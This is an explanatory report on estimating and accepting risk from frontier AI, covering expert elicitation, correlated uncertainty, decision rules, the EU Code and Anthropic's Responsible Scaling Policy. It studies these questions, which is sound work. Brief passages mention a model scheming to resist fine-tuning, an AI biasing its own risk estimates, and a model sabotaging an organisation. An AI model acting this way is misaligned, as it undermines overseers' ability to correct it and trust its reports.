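For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The researchers used an expert elicitation method called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first gave four numbers for each quantity independently: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers individually.

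With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert faced about 50 such questions in each round. This took so much time that the researchers used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios and language models for the rest.

The next step turns each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the researchers use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. (After eight heads in ten tosses, the gambler's beliefs about the trick coin's bias also form a beta distribution.) For quantities such as damage, they use a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is:

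**average = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6**

If an expert thinks the damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $900,000, the expected damage is $300,000. An analyst who used only the expert's best guess would underestimate it by a third.

### Sampling one expert at a time

To combine the distributions, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly loss. It repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of yearly losses that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

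The computer could instead choose an expert separately for each factor, but this would hide some of the disagreement. Suppose one expert thinks AI will not change the number of attacks or their success rate, while another thinks it will quadruple both. Taking both factors from the same expert multiplies the number of successful attacks by either 1 or 16, with an average of 8.5. Choosing separately gives a multiplier of 4 half of the time, although neither expert believes that figure, and lowers the average to 6.25.

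One expert can also dominate the average. If eight experts expect harm to double and the ninth expects it to rise a hundredfold, the average forecast is about a thirteenfold rise, although the typical expert expects only a doubling. A decision-maker should therefore see the whole distribution and the reasons for the highest estimate, because the ninth expert may have misunderstood the question or noticed something the others missed.

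Murray and colleagues found both problems and useful signals in their experts' answers. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline figure, apparently because the expert hadn't taken the baseline into account. They also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts apparently adjusted their ranges to the disagreement much more than others, although this does not show who was right.

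### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected yearly loss above the baseline. The increase was largest for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. A model that could do every benchmark task would raise the risk further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, so AI seemed to affect both the number of attacks and their quality.

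The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, more than three quarters of the simulated results were below the average increase estimated by the human experts, because a small number of very high results pulled the average up. In almost every scenario, the distribution of harm widened as the assumed ability of the AI rose. The four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not remove most of it.

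The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the risk, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, show a weakness in the method. Language models supplied the estimates for both. Their stated rationale was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. When the baseline has a long tail of very large losses, trimming that tail lowers the average even if AI makes no difference. Part of the apparent reduction may therefore come from the shape of the language models' ranges.

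Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They are more useful for identifying which steps AI might help with and where experts disagree. The results do not give a developer a figure to compare with a risk limit.

### Adding safeguards to the estimate

The risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that analysts could add a factor for the probability that an attacker gains this access. They left it out because determined attackers can currently get past the safeguards of even the most advanced AI models.

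A developer that includes this factor has to apply it only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose attacks cause losses of $100 million a year without AI and would cause $300 million if every attacker had unrestricted access to the model. If 10% of attackers gain access, and they are typical of all attackers, the expected loss is $100 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $120 million. Multiplying the whole $300 million by 10% would give $30 million, which would mean that releasing the model prevented most of the existing losses.

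If the attackers who gain access are also the ones who can do the most damage with the model's help, $120 million is too low.

### When errors rise together

The developer's own errors can be related in the same way. Suppose the developer is unsure how capable its model is. If an attacker gets past the safeguards, the chance that the model's help is enough is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The developer is also unsure about the safeguards, whose chance of failing is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.2.

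The averages are 0.5 and 0.105. If the two uncertainties are independent, the average chance that an attempt gets through and succeeds is 0.5 × 0.105 = 0.0525. If both chances are high or low together, it is (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.0905, which is 72% higher. The general rule is:

**average of the product = product of the averages + covariance**

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.038 when they always do.

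| Relation between the two uncertainties | Average chance of success per attempt | Probability of the worst combination (0.9 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0.0145 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.0525 | 25% |
| Both high or both low 75% of the time | 0.0715 | 37.5% |
| Always both high or both low | 0.0905 | 50% |

The developer's separate beliefs about the model and about the safeguards are the same in every row, so tests that examine only one of the two cannot show which row is right. A shared cause, such as a team that tested both in a hurry, would move the estimate towards the bottom of the table.

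Dependence has the opposite effect in the safety case for the seven-day limit. All the claims there have to be true, so overlapping doubts raise the chance of success from 0.432 to as much as 0.6, and assuming independence is cautious. In this example, harm occurs only if the model is useful and the safeguards fail, so overlapping errors raise the risk, and assuming independence understates it.

The steps of an attack can be related too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the model is equally likely to give the attacker a 50% chance of success at every step or a 90% chance at every step. The average chance per step is 70%, and multiplying that across five steps gives about 17%. But the average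 chance of completing the attack is about 31%, because the model is either weak at every step or strong at every step.

Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by making the steps depend on the same benchmark scores. Sampling one expert at a time also preserves differences between optimists and pessimists. Neither method accounts for a single expert's doubt that affects several steps at once, such as whether good benchmark scores predict success in a real attack.

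An analyst could represent such a doubt as another node in the Bayesian network, with arrows to every step it affects. But each added link needs its own estimate. As Jackson and colleagues note, five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45, and the uncertainty about the links can become so large that it defeats the purpose of adding them. When there is little evidence about a link, the developer can calculate the result under the most and least favourable assumptions, as in the table. If the decision is the same in both cases, the developer doesn't need to estimate the link.

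### Checking a model that has no track record

AI risk models describe catastrophes that have not happened, so no one can test them against a historical record, as insurers do with flood models. Jackson and colleagues reached this conclusion after a workshop with 22 experts, and called validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Malcolm Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so it is not an outside review of their method, but it discusses the problems openly.

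The historical record provides some evidence. In an earlier paper on their method, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. Cyber attacks are frequent enough to provide data, but victims often conceal them and sources report very different losses. As criminals start using AI routinely, it will also become harder to measure what they could do without it.

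Without observed outcomes, an analyst can still test how much the result depends on each input. If doubling the assumed number of attackers hardly affects which safeguard looks best, an error in that number matters less. If small changes to the inputs reverse the ranking, the developer should not rely on it. These tests reveal fragile conclusions, but a model with stable results can still be wrong about how attacks happen.

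The workshop participants largely agreed that analysts should use several models with different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of a loss, they may all show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, which may be all the developer needs to know. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach to weather forecasting, where analysts average several models and give more weight to those with better records. AI risk models have no such records, so analysts can't weight them this way. And if the models all rely on the same benchmarks and experts, their agreement provides little independent support.

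Because no list of scenarios is complete, several participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower limit on the total risk. A developer can use a lower limit to show that a risk is too high or to compare safeguards, but not to show that the total risk is acceptable.

Participants doubted that complex models were worthwhile with so little data, since a long chain of weakly supported numbers can look more accurate than a rough estimate but be less reliable.

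### Language models as experts

Since few people know both AI and the relevant type of attack well, researchers have started asking language models for estimates. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different expert roles. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

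The close match on probabilities does not show that the language model was accurate, because nobody knows whether the human experts were right. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because their roles were too similar. They sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could do harder tasks, even though they were told that it could do all the easier ones as well.

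*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports an experiment that compared language models' estimates with real outcomes. A panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, estimated the probabilities of 100 events whose outcomes were known but came after the model's training data ended. For this set, the panel's probabilities matched how often the events occurred more closely than did forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting community.

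The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in a cyber safety case would prove valid. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the answers varied by only about 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is repeatable, but its estimates could still be wrong, because a language model with a consistent bias would also give similar answers each time. Success at predicting public events may also not carry over to judging a company's safeguards, because there are few outcomes to learn from.

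Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risk from AI. If language models share a mistaken view of what AI can do, asking more models will not correct it. A more capable system might also recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Policymakers may trust human experts more, even where a language model predicts equally well. Many participants still wanted to test the approach because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining language models with human oversight, but the value of that oversight depends on how it is done. Murray and colleagues had one cybersecurity expert check all the language models' estimates for implausible values. When discussing their baseline models, they acknowledge that reviewers who start from finished figures may stay too close to them. A developer could reduce that risk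 by asking a few experts for their own estimates before showing them the language model's.

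## Rules for deciding on an uncertain estimate

To act on an estimate of risk, whether it comes from people or from language models, a developer needs a rule for comparing the estimate with the level of risk it will accept. Two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Regulators faced this problem when the US Environmental Protection Agency began supporting tools that show a distribution of possible risks. According to Thompson (2015), risk managers struggled to decide how to use a distribution instead of the single number they had before.

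### Two models and six rules

Suppose a developer has decided to accept a risk of at most 10⁻⁴ a year, or 1 in 10,000, that a model contributes to a catastrophe. (All numbers in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.) It has two models to judge:

- **Model A.** The developer knows that the risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year.
- **Model B.** The risk is 10⁻⁵ with a probability of 90% and 4 × 10⁻⁴ with a probability of 10%, because B may have a dangerous capability that the tests missed.

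B's expected risk is 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as A's. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and each model would bring benefits worth $20 million a year.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm must be less than the benefit | Passes ($5.0 million against $20 million) | Passes ($4.9 million against $20 million) |
| Expected risk must be at most 10⁻⁴ | Passes (5 × 10⁻⁵) | Passes (4.9 × 10⁻⁵) |
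| The 95th percentile must be at most 10⁻⁴ | Passes (5 × 10⁻⁵) | Fails (4 × 10⁻⁴) |
| The worst case must be at most 10⁻⁴ | Passes (5 × 10⁻⁵) | Fails (4 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Expected risk must be at most a third of 10⁻⁴ (a safety margin) | Fails | Fails |
| A dangerous capability counts as present unless its probability is below 5% | Passes | Fails until the developer adds safeguards |

### Expected harm, benefits and limits

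Weighing expected harm against benefit accounts for what people lose if a model isn't released. If the benefits were only $3 million a year, neither model would be worth releasing, although both would still meet the limit on expected risk.

The harms and benefits are difficult to value. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators calculated the benefit aviation provides for each expected death, using companies' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue may leave out large benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. The developer also receives much of the benefit, while other people would suffer most of the harm.

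With a limit on expected risk, the developer doesn't have to repeat this calculation for every model, although whoever sets the limit can take benefits into account. Many industries use two limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the developer adopted these limits, both of its models would fall between them, and it would have to look for affordable improvements to each.

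### Percentiles and worst cases

The true risk has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. B has a 10% chance of a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁴, so it fails a limit applied to the 95th percentile. It would pass if the limit applied to the 90th, because there is a 90% chance that its risk is only 10⁻⁵. The evidence gives no reason to prefer either percentile.

A percentile limit also does not restrict how high the risk could be beyond that percentile. Suppose B instead had a 4% chance of a risk of 1 in 100 a year. It would pass at the 95th percentile, but its expected risk would be about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, four times the limit. A developer that uses a percentile limit should therefore also limit expected risk.

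A small change in judgement can reverse the result at the 95th percentile. If the developer lowers the probability of the missed capability from 6% to 4%, B goes from failing to passing, while its expected risk falls only from 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. B would fail the limit on expected risk only if that probability were above about 23%.

A worst-case limit requires no probabilities, so it is useful when nobody can justify them. But the result depends on which cases the analyst includes. B would fail even if the chance of the higher risk were one in a million, and A would fail too if someone raised a remote possibility that its "known" risk was wrong. A less strict version applies the limit to the least favourable probability distribution that the developer considers reasonable. If the developer can only narrow B's chance of having the capability to between 5% and 20%, the expected risk is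 at most 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, and B passes.

Planners who deal with climate change and natural disasters often use a related method called robust decision making. They test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of these tests. Ziosi and colleagues think it is largely untested whether such methods suit advanced AI.

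### Safety margins and presumptions

A fixed safety margin does not distinguish between A and B. If expected risk must be at most half the limit, both pass, and if it must be at most a third, both fail. A margin that grows with the uncertainty would separate them. The developer might require no margin for A, whose risk it knows, and a fivefold margin for B. B would then fail, because its expected risk would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁵.

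If a capability is treated as present unless the developer can rule it out, the developer has to provide the evidence. An untested model counts as dangerous by default, whereas a percentile limit cannot be applied until someone supplies a distribution. The rule still needs a cut-off for how low the probability must be before the capability counts as ruled out. With a cut-off of 5%, B's 10% chance of having the capability is too high, so the developer has to treat the risk as 4 × 10⁻⁴ and add safeguards that reduce it by at least three quarters. With a cut-off of 15%, the developer could release B without those safeguards. Some developers have followed this rule by applying stricter safeguards as a precaution.

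### When the spread should matter

If the developer makes a single decision, cannot learn more before making it, and considers two catastrophes exactly twice as bad as one, it has no reason to prefer A to B. Under these conditions only the expected risk matters, and B's is slightly lower. Any of the three conditions may be false.

The developer may be able to test B before deciding whether to release it. If a test could show for certain whether B has the dangerous capability, the developer could release B only if it lacks the capability. The expected risk from this plan is 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, less than a fifth of A's. No test could improve the decision about A in this way. How long the developer should wait for a test depends on how reliable the test is and what would be lost by delaying.

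Exposure to the risk may also repeat. If the developer releases 100 models and people use each for ten years, the total exposure is 1,000 model-years. Lowering A's risk to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, the same as B's expected risk, makes the comparison exact.

| Models released | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 like A | 0.049 | 4.8% | 0.12% |
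| 100 like B, with one shared doubt | 0.049 | 4.2% | 0.62% |
| 100 like B, with a separate doubt about each | 0.049 | 4.8% | 0.12% |

In the middle row, the same missed capability is either in all 100 models or in none. The spread lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe but makes two or more about five times as likely. As with the trick coin, a shared unknown makes the events cluster. For a yearly risk *p*, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is:

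**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

The chance of at least one event in a period rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, because a second event in the same period adds nothing to it. Averaging the chances for a low *p* and a high *p* therefore gives a smaller result than calculating the chance from the average *p*.

When the doubts are independent, about ten of the 100 models will have the higher risk, and the total will be close to what the developer expected, so the spread for each model hardly matters. A developer therefore needs to know whether its doubts about different models have a common source, such as a shared safeguard or the same testing method. In *On the Treatment of Uncertainty and Variability in Making Decisions About Risk*, Bier and Lin (2013) warn that work on separating uncertainty from random variation may be largely wasted if its implications are not clear to the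 people who use it.

Whether the middle row is better or worse than the first depends on how losses grow with the number of catastrophes. If the first catastrophe would lead the developer to withdraw every model, only the chance of at least one catastrophe matters, and models like B are the better choice. But a second catastrophe might do more damage than the first, for example if hospitals were already full. If two catastrophes are four times as bad as one and three are nine times as bad, the expected loss is about 27% higher in the middle row than in the first.

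Some regulators build a similar aversion into their limits. In the Dutch nuclear industry, accidents that kill 10 × *N* people may have a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ *N*². The limit is therefore 10⁻⁵ for 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so the rule allows fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

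### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow it comply with the Act (CSET, 2025).

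Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer has to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

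- **the sources of risk**, such as improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment;
- **the assessment**, such as too little capability elicitation, or the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- **the safeguards**, which people may get around, switch off or subvert.

Under the Code, the developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not, or it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, details the safety margins and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Code invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data.

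The Code does not set a limit or the size of the margin. It also does not specify whether a developer should compare its limit with an expected value or a percentile, so the developer could accept or reject B, as long as it justified its method. The requirement to account for uncertainty does suggest a larger margin for B than for A.

Estimates can be expressed in words, such as "moderate", which makes a margin hard to check. The tiers must be defined in terms of capabilities, and estimates of risk are optional. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Measure 4.1 as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, but a developer can meet the wording of the Code with measurable thresholds for capability.

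A developer can also set a margin in terms of capability. If experts think a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 20 hours, the developer could require stronger safeguards once it can do 10-hour tasks. That margin might be too small for a developer that tests with a small token budget, since AISI's larger budget raised the measured time horizon about sevenfold.

CSET says that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it in advance, so they cannot relax it when a release is due. It also notes that developers are required to publish summaries of their reports only in limited circumstances. Outsiders may therefore never learn how large a safety margin was. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often failed to include safety margins.

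### The debate on risk thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Developers can define these thresholds in terms of capabilities or risk, and most have used capabilities. Koessler and colleagues consider whether developers should use risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm.

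One argument they give for a risk threshold is that it concerns what society cares about, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. Thresholds in the same units, such as expected deaths, would let a developer treat cyber attacks and biological weapons consistently. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and it helps ensure that someone acts on the estimate. A risk threshold also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

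The main argument against deciding by a risk threshold is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know their models while governments know more about attackers. A general-purpose technology also has so many effects that someone must decide which ones to include. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a strict threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

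A company that sets its threshold in advance can no longer adjust the limit, but it can still adjust its estimate, which partly cancels the benefit of setting the threshold early. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to influence the total estimate, but is also less likely to notice that several steps depend on the same uncertainty.

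"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that amount without further safeguards. When a new model was ready, the company would mostly compare the model's test results with that level. It could also estimate the risk directly, but the estimate would inform the decision without determining it. If the estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator.

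This approach does not remove errors in the risk estimate, which now affect where the capability threshold is set. But the company makes the estimate before it has a finished product waiting for release, and outsiders have more time to examine the estimate. However, the threshold can become outdated as attackers and defences change, which is one reason to keep estimating risk directly as a check. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to play a larger part if estimates improve, and would prefer regulators to set them because companies do not bear most of the harm.

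### Open problems in accepting risk

Limits vary widely even in established industries. In a comparison cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. The choice of limit can therefore matter far more than the choice between an expected value and a percentile, which changes the estimate for Model B by a factor of about eight.

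Ziosi and colleagues list inconsistency among developers as one of several unsolved problems in applying limits to AI. Some developers treat a capability threshold as a point to stop, while others treat it as a signal to add particular safeguards, so outsiders struggle to compare their decisions. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company.

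Another problem is how to add up different risks. If a model has three separate risks of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, each is within the limit of 10⁻⁴, but together they exceed it, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. They could do this because the hazards could be measured on the same scale. There is no agreed way to add deaths from a biological attack to discrimination or a loss of public trust, and developers' frameworks mostly do not explain how developers judge the total.

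Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Many estimate "marginal" risk, the increase over some baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each of five successive models adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the previous model's risk, each stays under a limit of 10⁻⁴ on the increase, but the total rises by 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify its own recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

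The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months of a release would not count harm from a biological weapon that takes an attacker several years to develop.

### The cost of too much caution

Developers also cause harm when they withhold a safe model or add unnecessary safeguards, because people lose the model's benefits. Suppose an extra safeguard would cut the risk from either A or B by three quarters. At $100 billion per catastrophe, it would prevent expected harm of $3.75 million a year from A and about $3.68 million from B. The safeguard is therefore worth adding to both models if it costs $2 million a year, including the value of the legitimate requests it blocks, and to neither if it costs $5 million. A limit at the 95th percentile would require it for B but not for A in both cases.

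The US National Academies raise the same objection in an appendix to their 2013 report *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*. They argue that basing decisions on the extremes of a distribution instead of its average usually wastes scarce resources and can make people cynical about regulation. In another publication, the National Academies conclude that average estimates minimise the social cost of errors, while upper bounds lead to overinvestment in reducing risk but protect people's health better. A society may reasonably choose the extra protection, but it should know how much more it is spending to get it.

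The case for averages is weaker when errors in one direction are harder to undo. A developer that delays a safe model can still release it later, but it cannot recall a dangerous model's files after publishing them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms. This justifies a larger margin for a model that could help cause a pandemic than for one that could help with petty fraud.

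### Counting the same doubt twice

Caution can also enter an estimate at several points without anyone choosing the total amount. Suppose an analyst multiplies three factors, such as the number of attempts, the chance that the safeguards fail and the chance that an attempt then succeeds. The best estimates give a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Each factor has a 5% chance of being more than three times its best estimate. If the factors are independent and each follows a common skewed curve called a lognormal distribution, the possible summaries are:

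| Figure given to the decision-maker | Yearly risk | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (median) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| Expected risk | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 28% |
| 95th percentile of the risk | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| All three factors at their 95th percentiles | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% |
| The same, with a fivefold safety margin | 6.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.001% |

The model easily passes a limit of 10⁻⁴ at the 95th percentile. It fails if the analyst uses a pessimistic value for each factor, because this combines three values that are unlikely to occur together. Adding the safety margin then counts the same uncertainty twice, and the developer ends up guarding against an outcome with a probability of about 1 in 90,000 when it may have intended 1 in 20.

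The calculation changes if the three factors rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where one mistake would push all of them up, 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ is the 95th percentile of the risk, and using three pessimistic values is not too cautious. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether an estimate is too cautious without considering how the errors in its factors are related.

A margin on top of cautious inputs can also be justified if it covers something the inputs do not. A developer that has tested its model with a generous token budget and with refusals removed has already allowed for much of the risk of weak elicitation, and should not add a margin for it. But those tests do not cover tools invented after release, so a margin for later improvements would not count the same risk twice.

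Whether to add a margin to the two-term bound on a mistaken safety argument also depends on whether its inputs are best estimates or ceilings. Model B's expected risk is calculated in the same way as that bound, with 90% confidence in a risk of 10⁻⁵ and a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁴ if the claim is wrong. If 4 × 10⁻⁴ is a best estimate, the total of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ is an expected risk, and the developer may have reason to add a margin. If it is a ceiling, the total is already an upper limit, and a further margin for the same possible mistake would count it twice. To avoid this, the developer can record whether it has allowed for each doubt in the inputs, in the margin or nowhere, and include that record when it explains its margins to the AI Office.

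## What developers decided when tests could not settle the question

The rules for judging Models A and B all compare a number with a limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly had to decide without such a number, using test results that could have come from either a dangerous model or a harmless one. They have relied on capability thresholds, precautionary safeguards and qualitative ratings.

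### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if its models reached set levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

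A promise of this kind is easy to apply when tests show whether a model has passed the threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy in February 2026, it wrote that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

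Anthropic was unsure whether the stricter safeguards were needed, so it applied them as a precaution, starting in May 2025. This protected its own models. Anthropic had also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, but its uncertainty turned out to be a weak argument for asking them to take the same precautions.

An earlier version of the policy included a safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer" intended to leave room for models to grow before they reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence, so it used rough predictions.

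Besides uncertainty, Anthropic attributed the change to slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the policy's higher requirements alone. It pointed to a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described the strongest level of security for a model's files as "currently not possible". Expecting to break its own promise would have given Anthropic a reason to rewrite the policy even if its tests had been perfect.

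### What version 3 requires

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic has to describe the threats, the evidence about capabilities and the safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

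The policy still contains capability thresholds, but they now indicate when a developer should make a strong argument for safety. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each level, an approach Anthropic came to regard as too rigid. The new approach resembles a safety case and lets the company take account of evidence that nobody anticipated when the threshold was written. However, Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

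The company's experts draft each report, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusion.

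Under Version 3, there is also no risk rating that automatically stops a release. The old policy prohibited releasing a model that crossed a threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment if it has a highly capable model and a significant lead over competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It later clarified that it is still free to pause in other circumstances.

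In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The ratings of February 2026

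Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers four threats. It focuses mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating | Main measures in place |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Monitoring, security controls, tests for dangerous goals |
| AI automates research and development | Very low | Monitoring of capabilities, tests for dangerous goals |
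| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, searches for ways around the safeguards |
| Better-resourced groups make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Monitoring of capabilities |

Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It did not put a probability on any of the four ratings. It wrote that the probabilities for automated research were hard to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

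Anthropic applied the lightest safeguards to the threat with the highest and least certain rating, because Opus 4.6 could not yet help enough with new kinds of weapons to need stronger ones. If the company had assumed the model had a capability until it could rule it out, substantial uncertainty would have been a reason for stronger safeguards. Under its new policy, the company does plan to extend the classifiers to the most likely routes to such weapons.

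### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic reached its rating for automated research after its tests had stopped being useful. The company worries that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that a model with dangerous goals could end up doing the research. Under version 3, a model reaches the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

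Nobody can test for that directly, so Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could not do this, it presumably could not replace whole research teams. The report gives five pieces of evidence:

- **Software problems.** The model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult problems.
- **First set of research tasks.** It reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most of them.
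- **Second set of research tasks.** It scored 0.613. Anthropic had intended to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only for scores below 0.6.
- **Pace of improvement.** Progress seemed steady over the previous year, but Anthropic had low confidence in this.
- **Staff survey.** According to Anthropic, none of 16 technical employees thought that the model, with better supporting software, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

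The employee survey became the main evidence because Opus 4.6 had exceeded the limit on one test and another had become too easy for it. Employees said that the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These observations are useful because they concern abilities that short tests with clear answers do not measure.

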